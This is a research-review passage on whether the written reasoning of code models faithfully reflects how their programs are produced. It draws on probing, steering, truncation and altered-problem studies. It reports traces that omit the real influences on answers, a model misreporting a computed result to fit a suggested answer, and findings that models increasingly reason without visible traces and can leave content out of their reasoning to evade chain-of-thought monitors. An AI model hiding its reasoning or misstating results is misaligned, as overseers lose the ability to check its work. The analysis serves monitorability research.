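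*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces TracePile, a collection of 2.6 million such examples for training models to follow code execution step by step.

The training also makes reasoning more specific. Thakur and colleagues compared a Qwen model's explanations before and after training on their data and found that, by their measure, the variety of technical details such as variable names and values rose by 761%. They also tested how well an explanation's internal consistency predicted a correct answer, and the score rose only from 0.502 to 0.567, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers tend to trust detailed reasoning, but the consistency of these more detailed explanations was still a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

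A model trained on backwards reasoning doesn't necessarily reason backwards itself. When it gets a new problem, no finished program exists yet, so whatever it writes first can influence what comes later.

The Berkeley simulators provide some evidence that the imitated thoughts can be useful. Niousha and colleagues trained some Qwen models on students' code alone and others on the same code preceded by GPT-5's reconstructed thoughts. They then measured the distance between the distribution of test results for each model's code and the distribution for the students' code, with 0 meaning identical. On familiar problems, adding the thoughts cut the distance from about 0.15 to 0.05. On new problems, it gave no improvement, with distances of 0.01 to 0.03 without the thoughts and 0.04 to 0.05 with them. The gain on familiar problems has two possible explanations. The thoughts might improve the code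 each time the simulator writes them, or learning to produce them might have changed the model in a way that improved its code whether or not it writes them.

### Putting the code first

One way to separate these explanations is to make the model write the program before the reasoning. A language model generates text in order, so reasoning that follows the program can't affect it. Any benefit from such reasoning must come from training.

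In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that keeps the reasoning separate from the code, so they could train models on the two parts in either order. Models that learned to write the code first and explain it afterwards did better than models that learned to reason first. The relative improvement was 9.86%, which would raise a score of 50% to about 55%. In their plain-language summary, they report that the usual order, with reasoning first, did not significantly improve code quality.

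This casts doubt on the common assumption that reasoning helps a code model because the model uses it to plan. In the better-performing arrangement, the explanation cannot be a plan because the model writes it after the code. Even if the explanation were detailed, correct and in full agreement with the program, deleting it would leave the program unchanged. In the terms introduced earlier, it could be sufficient but it could not be necessary.

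The result is weaker evidence about models that do reason first. One possible explanation is that a model trained to reason first learns to rely on the good reasoning in its dataset, then has to rely on its own weaker reasoning on new problems. If so, reasoning written before the code does influence it, but sometimes makes it worse. The experiment also used training on worked examples, whereas many recent reasoning models get further training through trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. The best order could be different for those models.

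Reasoning that appears above the code may have been written after it. Someone could take an explanation that a model wrote after its code, move it above the code and adjust the tenses. The agreement score would stay the same, because the judge looks for the same claims in the same program. The order of the text also doesn't show whether a model can settle on a program internally while it is still writing its reasoning, which is a separate question.

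### The objection that this reasoning is accurate

The researchers who make this data could fairly object that their reasoning is more trustworthy than explanations from models that don't run the code, which often get the details wrong. Jung and colleagues compared examples that Qwen3-32B wrote using a log with ones in which the same model traced the code without it. OpenAI's o3 checked the intermediate steps of 200 samples for errors and rated 91.5% correct with the log and 73.0% without. Thakur and colleagues found that accuracy also mattered for training. A model trained on explanations that another model had merely judged to be good scored 59.3% at predicting what programs return, while one trained with their full method scored 68.2%.

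This is a good argument for using the data. It also gives some support to the claim that the explanations are faithful. Jung and colleagues describe the steps in a log as causally linked to the final outcome, which is correct, since the program returns 9 and 13 because it sorted the list and compared the gaps. An explanation that follows the log correctly is a faithful account of how the program produced its output.

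A reader who wants to know how a code model works needs to know how it produced the program. Running the program reveals nothing about that, because the program has already been chosen. Suppose the program for finding the two closest numbers had compared every pair instead of sorting. On the list [13, 1, 23, 9] it would find gaps of 12, 10, 4, 22, 8 and 14, and return 13 and 9. A model could narrate that run just as accurately as a run of the sorting program. It will write reasoning that matches whichever program it receives, without explaining why that program was chosen.

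If the narrator added a reason for choosing the program, such as speed, readers could not confirm it from the log or the code. The check that Thakur and colleagues use covers only names, values and control flow, so it does not test the parts of the reasoning about the choice of program.

In the IBM pipeline, the actual reason for choosing a program is on record. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Four of the five candidate programs passed the same 18 tests and formed a group with a score of 4 × 18 = 72. The fifth passed 5 tests, for a score of 5. The four included programs that used a loop and one that called itself. Given 48 and 18, both kinds go through the same pairs, (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and return 6.

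The pipeline chose that group because it had the highest score, and chose that program from the group because it was the shortest and most readable. The narrator had no access to the scores or the other candidates. It could explain each remainder correctly, pass every check against the log and agree completely with the code, but it had no information about why the pipeline chose this program.

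## Programs settled before the reasoning ends

A code model that starts without a finished program may still settle on one long before it stops reasoning, and anything it writes after that point describes a choice it has already made. Sometimes the model visibly drafts the whole program in its reasoning trace and then copies it out. The network's activations could also fix the choice before the model writes anything about it, which a reader of the trace would not see.

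### Code drafted inside the trace

Returning the two closest numbers in a list is problem 20 of HumanEval Pro, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, and *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* includes a breakdown of one model's trace for it. Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning, followed by a correct program of 12 lines and 103 tokens. The trace divides up like this:

| What the text does | Tokens |
|---|---|
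| Works out what the task asks | 1,175 |
| Chooses a method | 1,496 |
| Drafts code | 1,541 |
| Revises code | 2,923 |
| Writes out the solution | 84 |
| Checks the solution | 211 |

The trace already contains the complete function when the final 211 tokens of checking begin. A judge would find that nearly every claim in the trace matches the program, but only because the program is already written there. The agreement score would mostly measure how accurately the model copies code from its trace.

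If Qwen3-32B really worked out its program by drafting and revising, a reader can still learn a good deal about where the program came from by following the drafts in the trace. But the useful part would be the text before the final check, especially the 1,496 tokens on choosing a method, and an agreement score gives that text no more weight than the check itself. The original problem also remains for the first draft, because the prose before it may or may not reveal what determined it.

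Checking makes up a large part of such traces. The researchers labelled the segments of 104 traces by function, and in code generation 34.3% of the segments checked a proposed answer, second only to the 43.0% that formed a plan. A check can change the program if it finds a bug. If it finds none, it adds several true claims about code the model has already written, and each raises the agreement score. The researchers also warn that text checking a solution doesn't show that the model checked it internally.

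### Cutting traces short

If the program is settled early, the model shouldn't need the rest of the trace. To find out how much reasoning a correct program needs, the researchers first ran Qwen3-32B five times with reasoning on and five times with it off. Reasoning raised the average pass rate from 71.1% to 76.5% on HumanEval Pro and from 3.5% to 7.9% on BugsInPy, a collection of real bugs from Python projects. On MBPP Pro, another set of short Python problems, the rate rose from 68.1% to 69.5%, a difference small enough to be chance, although the model typically generated over 2,000 reasoning tokens per task.

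The researchers then took stored traces from four reasoning models and cut each one at a chosen point. They gave Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning off, the original task and the shortened trace, had it write a new program, and ran that program against the benchmark's tests. Writing a new program could change the result even if nothing were cut from the trace, so they also had Qwen3-32B write programs from the full traces for comparison. Programs written from full traces passed about as often as the original programs, within 0.6 percentage points on the two code generation benchmarks and 1.0 on BugsInPy.

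Keeping only the first half of each trace caused no statistically significant loss for any model on any benchmark. The results for Qwen3-32B's own traces show why this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The top row comes from the earlier runs with reasoning off, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

| Reasoning supplied to the writer | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro | BugsInPy |
|---|---|---|---|
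| None | 71.1% | 68.1% | 3.5% |
| First quarter | 72.0% | 67.9% | 6.8% |
| First half | 74.2% | 69.5% | 7.7% |
| First three quarters | 76.2% | 69.3% | 8.7% |
| All of it | 76.8% | 70.1% | 7.7% |

On HumanEval Pro, the pass rate climbs with each additional quarter of the reasoning trace. With only the first quarter, it is close to the rate with no reasoning, yet even that drop is not statistically significant. A gap of 4.8 points is about eight tasks out of 164, and the researchers corrected for 180 comparisons, which reduces false alarms but makes small real losses harder to detect. For this model, the figures fit a modest contribution from the whole trace better than a program settled by the halfway mark. Among the other models, half a trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did as well as a full one (79.1% against 78.7%), while half a trace from QwQ-32B scored about three points lower than a full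 one.

Another rule cut each trace shortly after the first complete function appeared. On the code generation benchmarks, this removed between 31% and 46% of the reasoning on average, so a good deal of text usually follows the first draft. Some of that text may matter, since cutting it lowered the pass rate of Qwen3-32B's traces on HumanEval Pro from 76.8% to 73.8%, though it slightly raised the pass rate of QwQ-32B's traces on MBPP Pro. The first draft is not necessarily the model's final program, as the 2,923 tokens of revision in the example suggest.

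### Being able to do without the trace

Even if the later half of a trace could be removed without any loss, it wouldn't follow that the model had settled on its program by the halfway point.

As in other rebuilding tests, one difficulty is that the model writing the program can fill gaps from its own knowledge and can pass with a program different from the original. Here it could solve most of the code generation tasks without a trace, so when it was given half a trace, that half may have contributed little to many of its successes.

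More fundamentally, a model can use reasoning it doesn't need. A traveller who knows the way to the station may still follow the signs. They would still get there if the signs were taken down, but might go the wrong way if the signs were turned round.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran both versions of this experiment on five small open models. One task was to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. The models changed their answers in only 2% to 14% of cases, depending on the model, when their reasoning was replaced with an ellipsis, but in 52% to 78% when it was replaced with similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. This suggests that the models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but often followed it when it was present.

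### Answers that researchers can read before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues were mainly interested in what the models had worked out beforehand. They gave each model yes-or-no questions from four tasks and recorded its activations at the last token before its reasoning began. For each layer of the network, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

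$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. To predict the answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations on that question pointed in that direction. A simple classifier like this, trained to read information out of a network's activations, is called a probe.

Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes scored at least 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

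Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answers by adding a multiple of **w** to the model's activations at every token as it wrote, a technique called steering. This flipped answers more often than steering equally hard in an unrelated direction, and the difference was largest in the bigger models. In one case, steering towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi led the model to write that he is a basketball player and then give the answer that followed. The trace and the answer agreed, even though the researchers had pushed the model towards that answer.

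Agreement between reasoning and answer was still somewhat informative in this experiment. To test the consistency of a judge model that had reviewed flipped cases, the researchers reclassified a random 200 of them. The judge had originally found that the answer did not follow from the stated reasoning in 148 of these. A check for agreement would have caught those 148 and missed the other 52. But strong steering garbles a model's reasoning, so an early choice that arises naturally would probably leave fewer visible contradictions.

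Cox and colleagues applied steering throughout the response, including the tokens that state the answer, so it may have changed the final choice directly instead of altering an early decision. The results also may not apply to models trained to reason at length. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. The researchers guess that more of the decision happens during the written reasoning in such models.

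### Looking inside coding agents

Programming is very different from answering yes-or-no questions. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), Silva, Tu and Monperrus trained probes on two open models working as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. The data covered 22,714 attempts at 1,231 real software tasks. The probes could predict from a model's activations whether the current version of the code passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83.

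The probes could also predict whether the code would pass at later steps. For one of the models, AUC fell from about 0.77 at the current step to 0.55 25 steps ahead on one benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that agents anticipate programs they haven't written yet. They also cite a 2026 study by Carlo Di Cicco, which found that probes can predict whether code will be correct before the model generates it.

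The long-range results could have less striking explanations. The code's test result can change only when the agent edits the code, and the median attempt had two edits in about 52 steps, so the code 25 steps ahead may often be the code the agent already has. A probe could also do better than chance by detecting which tasks are hard. More importantly for transparency, the activations might reveal that an agent will probably succeed without revealing whether it will sort the list or check every pair. To show that the program was settled in advance, a probe would need to predict which method the agent will use.

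### How far ahead models plan

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that detailed planning is short-range. They trained probes on activations from throughout the reasoning, across 12 kinds of task. One of their models was Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the trace about the two closest numbers.

In one task, Qwen3-32B had to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. While the model was still counting, the probe predicted its final answer at close to chance. Right after the model counted the last digit, the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer jumped to 94%. The model seems not to have had the answer until it had written out the count.

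On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe picked up a signal within the first few tokens. But answers read from this early signal were less accurate than the ones Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning, and much less accurate than the ones it gave after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan worked out in advance.

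This fits the results of Cox and colleagues better than it may seem, since their probes were strongest where reasoning helped least. If code follows the same pattern, a model might lean towards sorting as soon as it reads "two closest numbers" but decide how to handle ties or empty lists only as it writes. The early part of the trace would then restate a choice the model had already made, while later parts would record decisions as it made them. This is a conjecture, because none of the 12 tasks in Xu and colleagues' study involved writing code.

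Even a probe that could read "sort" from the activations before the trace began would not show that the reasoning was post-hoc. The probe might be responding to the word "closest", which often goes with sorting, while the model still made the choice in its reasoning. The information may also be present in a form that the model can't yet use. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had code models predict the output of short Python programs, and compared what a probe could read at each layer with what the model's remaining layers could decode from the same activations. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the correct answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could decode it, a gap of about 38% of the network's depth. And if the model has a usable early preference, the written reasoning may still overturn it, as the misleading reasoning about anachronisms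 did. To show that a trace is post-hoc, researchers need evidence that the early state fixes the program whatever the trace contains.

### Tasks that are too hard without writing

The best reply to worries about early commitment is that it can't happen on every task. A model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has no solution to rationalise at the start, so some of the work has to appear in the text, where a reader can see it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) credits this argument to Emmons and colleagues (2025), who pointed out that the well-known cases of misleading reasoning came from tasks that models could do without written reasoning. When Emmons and colleagues tested models on tasks that did require it, monitors reading the traces caught almost everything they were meant to detect.

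The argument gives readers a good reason to trust traces more on hard tasks. Suppose a task is hard enough to justify 90% confidence that the trace is faithful before the reader compares it with the code. With the match rates from the earlier illustration, a match raises that confidence only to 91%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from knowing that the model needed the trace, rather than from the match.

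How often the argument applies depends on the benchmark. Qwen3-32B's pass rates with and without reasoning imply that it could also solve between 62% and 93% of the HumanEval Pro tasks it solved with reasoning when reasoning was off. On BugsInPy, it failed without reasoning on at least 56% of the bugs it fixed with reasoning, so a matching trace deserves more trust there, although the model fixed few bugs either way.

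Bürger and colleagues accept that some tasks require written reasoning but show that traces can still leave out important influences on the answer. Their test compares a model's answers with and without some piece of information in the prompt, such as a patient's sex in a medical case. Let p₁ be the probability of a particular diagnosis when the prompt includes the information, and p₀ the probability when it doesn't. The information must then have influenced at least

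$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the cases in which the model gave that diagnosis with the information present. For example, if the probability rises from 40% to 50%, then R is 0.2, and at least one in five of those diagnoses owed something to the information. A trace that reported its influences should mention the information at least that often.

To rule out answers the model had ready in advance, Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where it would give the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time if it had to answer immediately. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, and the traces almost never mentioned either influence.

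Their explanation is that a model may need its trace for one part of a task and not for another. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values but account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. The same could easily happen in programming, as in the earlier example of a model that follows its written plan to sort but takes the rule for ties from a comment in the prompt. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable about a particular influence when the model has to spend many consecutive steps working on that influence. This is a much stricter condition than the model finding the whole task hard.

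### More problems solved without visible reasoning

The set of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

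One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. AISI gave models maths problems to solve without written working, and estimated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems of about 6 minutes. Models may therefore no longer need to show any working on some problems that once required it.

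The trend seems likely to continue, because it comes from the same improvements that make models better overall. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without a written trace as the base model's perplexity falls, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to the network's architecture also improve this ability, and later training can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but predicts that monitoring through the trace will get harder as models improve.

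AISI also found that models are gaining control over their reasoning. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving out particular content when told to, 凤凰网科技 reports, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

The 40-minute figure doesn't transfer directly to programming. The answer to a maths problem can be very short, which leaves a model little room to work once it starts answering, but a program may run to hundreds of tokens, and each line can help the model write the next. Switching off the reasoning therefore hinders a model less when it is writing code. For some programming tasks, the model may not need the reasoning trace even if it could not have planned the whole solution in its activations.

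Anyone relying on the argument from difficulty therefore has to retest how difficult the task is for each new model. The simplest test is to run the task several times with reasoning switched off. If the model never succeeds, its trace probably helped it solve the task when reasoning was on. If it usually succeeds, the task's difficulty gives no extra reason to trust a trace that matches the code.

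## Reasoning and code produced by the same shallow pattern

A familiar phrase in the prompt can trigger both a model's reasoning and its code, so the two match even though neither depends on the other. Textbooks, tutorials and online answers usually explain a well-known method alongside a program that uses it. A model trained on such text can reproduce both the explanation and the program without working out whether the method suits the problem.

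### The closest hours on a clock

The following example is constructed and does not come from a real model. The numbers in [1, 9, 13, 23] are now hours on a 24-hour clock, and the task is to return the two closest hours. The correct answer is 23 and 1, which are only two hours apart across midnight. A model that associates "closest" with sorting and comparing neighbours might write:

> The two closest hours must be neighbours once the list is sorted, so the code can sort it, compare neighbours, and return the pair with the smallest gap.

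The model then writes the same program as before, which returns 9 and 13. The program matches all four claims in the trace, so the agreement score is 1. The trace and the program are both wrong because neither compares the last hour with the first.

Testing might not reveal the mistake. The program fails only when the gap across midnight is the smallest, which has a 1/n² chance of happening if n clock times are chosen at random. With four clock times, the chance is 1 in 16, so five random tests would miss the error about 72% of the time.

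A careful reader could spot the error, because the first sentence of the trace is false unless 23 and 1 count as neighbours. But an agreement score cannot detect an error that the trace and the program share, because it compares them only with each other, not with the task.

Real models make similar mistakes. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examines programs that language models write for hard optimisation problems. One is the Travelling Purchaser problem, in which a buyer may skip cities where they buy nothing. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote programs that force the route through every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem. In the paper's words, "the LLM names the problem before it reads it". The code shows the mistake, but it doesn't show whether each model's reasoning made the same substitution.

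### Small models that learned to skip a step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how a model might come to write a reasoning step that its answer doesn't use. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on chains made of a prompt, one reasoning step and an answer:

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

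The numbers wrap round at 97, as hours do at 24, so 18 − 19 gives 96. The researchers generated two million chains and corrupted some by replacing either a number in the prompt or the first number in the step, always keeping the original answer. For example, replacing 18 with 50 in the step gives 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96. If the training data contain many chains with corrupted steps, a model will predict the answers better by ignoring the step and calculating from the prompt.

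On an uncorrupted chain, a model that uses the step and a model that skips it both write 18 − 19 and then 96. Wang and colleagues therefore used two kinds of measure. The main consistency-based measure looks at the chains a model writes by itself and counts how often a wrong step precedes a right answer. The main intervention-based measure replaces the number in the model's step with a random one and counts how often the model's preferred answer stays the same:

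$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\#(\text{wrong step, right answer})}{\#(\text{wrong step})}, \qquad \text{non-flip rate} = \frac{\#(\text{answer unchanged})}{\#(\text{steps altered})}.$$

If someone changes the step to 50 − 19, a model that uses the step should answer 31, while a model that skips it will still answer 96.

With little corruption in the steps, both measures stayed close to zero, so the models were using their steps. They did so even with no corruption, when both routes to the answer would have fitted the training data perfectly. Wang and colleagues think that training favours the simpler rule, because getting the answer from the step takes one operation instead of the two needed from the prompt. When they made the prompts harder, the models kept using the steps at higher levels of corruption. Beyond a threshold level of corruption, both measures rose sharply.

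The same model could also change what it calculated its answers from during training. In one run, the researchers corrupted 1% of the prompts and 10% of the steps. The model first learned the format and then calculated its answers from the step. Later, it was close to guessing whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. By the end, it calculated its answers from the prompt, so the prompt produced both the step and the answer, which is the common-cause structure.

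We can use these results to roughly estimate how much evidence a match provides. Suppose the final model makes mistakes in about 10% of its steps, as its training data did. Its answers would still follow from its steps about 90% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for a model that uses its steps. A single match would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, whereas altering a single step would almost always distinguish the two models.

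They also tested prompts containing a cue to the answer, such as multiplication by 0, and concluded that such shortcuts encourage skipping. This conclusion is harder to rely on because they report a lower non-flip rate on the prompts with shortcuts, which by the paper's own definition would mean less skipping. Also, if the last factor is 0, altering the step won't change the answer even in a model that follows the step perfectly.

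The models in this study had three layers and did only arithmetic. When they skipped the step, they still did the full calculation, so they weren't using a shallow pattern. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce answers that don't depend on the reasoning written above them, but it doesn't show how often this happens in code models.

### Rewritten programming problems

If a code model relies on familiar wording, rewording a task should make it less accurate. Changing the task but keeping the familiar wording should often produce the old solution. Researchers have tried both changes.

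*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on problems in the style of LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first rewrote each of 100 problems in seven ways, giving 700 altered problems. Some of the seven kinds of rewrite told the problem as a story, moved it to a new setting or added an irrelevant constraint, and two reversed or subtly changed the goal.

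Rewording the problems often changed pass rates, but it didn't always lower them. When the rewrite moved the problem to a new setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate fell from 90.0% to 35.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 95.0% to 89.8%. When the rewrite changed the examples, Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate rose from 19.0% to 54.3%. The exact figures are doubtful, because Llama's 54.3% is higher than any of the scores the paper gives it on easy, medium or hard problems, and Claude's results by difficulty imply an overall rate nearer 26%. Both sets of figures still show a large drop for Claude. Roh and colleagues suggest that Claude had been using surface patterns in the original wording to retrieve code.

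In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) changed the task instead. They altered 300 competition problems with known solutions so that the old solution would fail. One problem asks for the largest number of time slots that don't overlap, which the standard method finds by repeatedly taking the slot that finishes earliest. The altered version gives each slot a type and limits switches between types, so the standard method no longer works. Of 1,212 candidate problems, 598 passed the researchers' checks.

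The two newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted 52 altered problems each. Newer versions have since replaced both.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on original problems | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Pass rate on altered problems | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| The same, when asked to reason first | 69.9% | 74.1% |
| Share of failures that reused the old algorithm | 19.2% | 12.8% |
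| The same, when asked to reason first | 18.1% | 9.2% |

The drop in pass rate is weak evidence of a shallow pattern, because many of the altered problems are harder. The failures that reused the old algorithm are better evidence. Multiplying their share of all failures by the failure rate suggests that GPT-5.4 reused the old algorithm in about 8% of its attempts when it was not asked to reason and 5% when it was. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures are about 6% and 2%. Reasoning therefore seems to help models notice that a problem has changed, but they sometimes use the old algorithm even after reasoning.

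The models solved the altered problem more often when given the original as a reference, but a larger share of their remaining failures reused the old algorithm (27.5% for GPT-5.4 and 17.7% for Claude Opus 4.5).

Song and colleagues also sorted 400 failed programs from GPT-4o by hand and found that 42.3% used the old solution and 9.0% had ordinary bugs. In their main table, GPT-4o's share of old solutions is 19.7%, so the true rate is uncertain. In one altered problem, the models' programs passed every sampled test using a rule that is wrong for the task. This is the same danger as in the clock example.

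### Whether the reasoning failed along with the code

Neither study measured how often the reasoning and the code contained the same mistake. Song and colleagues classified the programs but not the reasoning that preceded them. Roh and colleagues scored the programs and read some of the responses. In some of the cases they describe, the reasoning and the code share a mistake, and in others they don't.

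In one problem, the goal is to find the smallest number of letters left over after splitting a string into dictionary words. The rewritten version changed the goal to the largest number. Gemini 2.5 Flash still described a method for finding the smallest number and wrote a program that did so. Its reasoning and code agreed perfectly, but both solved the original problem. The program passed the tests because nobody had updated them for the new goal. The same testing fault affects the paper's other results for reversed goals.

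On another problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code did not match its reasoning. The task was to find the smallest total increase to a list of numbers that would leave at least one number at or above a threshold in every run of three. Claude restated this condition correctly, but its program raised every number to the threshold. For the list [2, 3, 0, 0, 2] and a threshold of 4, the program returned 13 when the answer was 3. An agreement score would have caught this mistake because nothing in the program corresponds to runs of three.

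Pass rates can't show which kind of failure is more common. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) notes that they don't show whether a failure began early in the reasoning or developed later. To check, someone could run the judge from *ReCode* on the programs that reused an old algorithm and count how often it finds flawed reasoning with matching code.

The closest existing evidence comes from maths and puzzles. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems to make 164 new ones and examined models' reasoning as well as their answers. In one problem, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and applied the usual Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi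 problem, and a model treated the statement as a typo.

Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a trace with the solutions to the old and new problems. Accuracy dropped sharply only once about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the old solution, so the reasoning and the answer tended to go wrong together. This doesn't establish a common cause, because the faulty reasoning may have led to the wrong answer. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to correct the reasoning and see whether the answer changed.

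### Hints that affect both the reasoning and the code

A hint in the prompt can also be a common cause. In the earlier maths question, a hint towards B led a model both to choose B and to write a derivation of it.

Suggesting a wrong answer can mislead a model even when it writes code and a computer calculates the result. In an early experiment with GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice maths questions, such suggestions lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 83.0% when it reasoned in words, and from 95.8% to 90.7% when it wrote and ran Python. In most of the affected Python cases, the code was right and GPT-4o misreported its result. For example, one program returned about 0.0452, and GPT-4o presented this as the suggested fraction 51/3448, which is about 0.0148. A check for agreement would catch that error. In one case, however, the program itself produced the suggested answer of 1/2 instead of 7/20, because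 it treated two related events as independent. The suggestion may have shaped the whole solution, although a single case could also be an ordinary mistake.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) similarly found that adding code did not make models more robust on maths questions with varied wording. Any error in turning the question into a program is "executed with certainty".

In programming, a hint can influence a model's code without suggesting an answer. *The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports 46,535 experiments on tasks that several algorithms can solve, changing only the context around the task. On one problem, Claude Sonnet 4 used one method for finding prime numbers in all five runs when the prompt stressed performance and another in all five when it stressed readability, and every program passed.

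A request for performance is a sensible reason to change the algorithm, and a trace might well mention it. But irrelevant details also changed which algorithm models chose. When calculating Fibonacci numbers, models chose a memory-saving method in 35% of runs with no added context, and in 68% to 84% of runs when the prompt included a detail such as a team name or project code. Across the study, changing such details shifted the choice of algorithm by an average of 26 percentage points, though the median shift was zero. The average probably includes some noise, because it is based on the largest difference between cues, with only five runs per cue.

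Narula and colleagues studied the code but not the reasoning. The two could still agree when such a cue is present. A trace might contain "each number depends only on the previous two, so keep just those", followed by a program that does that. The statement is true and matches the code, but it would be equally true in runs where the model chose another method, so it doesn't explain why adding a team name made this method more common.

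Sometimes the wording of a question is enough to sway a model's answer, with no added hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, explaining that they are in different hemispheres. When the researchers reversed the question, it usually answered "no" again, and in one response it argued that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents. Each argument supports its own answer, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two responses.

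By a strict definition, the rate of such contradictory pairs ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards "yes" or "no" and then justify that answer, but accept that the wording may instead change which facts a model recalls.

Rates like these depend on how researchers set up the test. *Lie to Me* (2026), which gives reasoning models six types of hint, warns that its more explicit wording may make models more likely both to follow a hint and to mention it.

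Reasoning that never mentions a hint may still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful. The hint could change the reasoning, which could then determine the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers several ways this might happen, including a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. The answer would then depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning would be incomplete. A reader could learn something from it and still be unable to predict that deleting a team name would change the program.

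### The objection that recognition is the real process

Arguably, a trace produced by a familiar pattern hides nothing. If the word "closest" leads the model to sort and compare neighbours, a trace that describes those steps is accurate. Experienced programmers also often write the usual solution to a problem without deriving it again.

The trace describes the method accurately, but it also gives a reason for it, that the two closest hours must be neighbours once the list is sorted. This is false on a clock, so a model that relied on this reason should change its method there, while one that only recognised a phrase will keep using the method wherever the phrase appears. Because the trace presents a derivation when the model only recognised a phrase, it misleads the reader about when the program will fail.

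A more accurate trace would read: "This looks like the problem of finding the two closest numbers, which people usually solve by sorting." That would prompt a reader to ask how this task differs from the usual one and to notice the mention of a clock. This benefit would not raise the trace's agreement score, and a strict scorer might even lower it, because no line of the program confirms how the model recognised the problem.

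Knowing that a model relied on recognition can be very useful for predicting its failures. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested three models on 992 problems from Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming puzzles. Sometimes a model's program returned a fixed number instead of calculating one. These numbers matched the published answer 44.3% of the time for the first 100 problems, which people discuss widely online, and 0.1% of the time from problem 401 onward. A reader who knew that a program contained a remembered answer would trust it only if the problem was famous.

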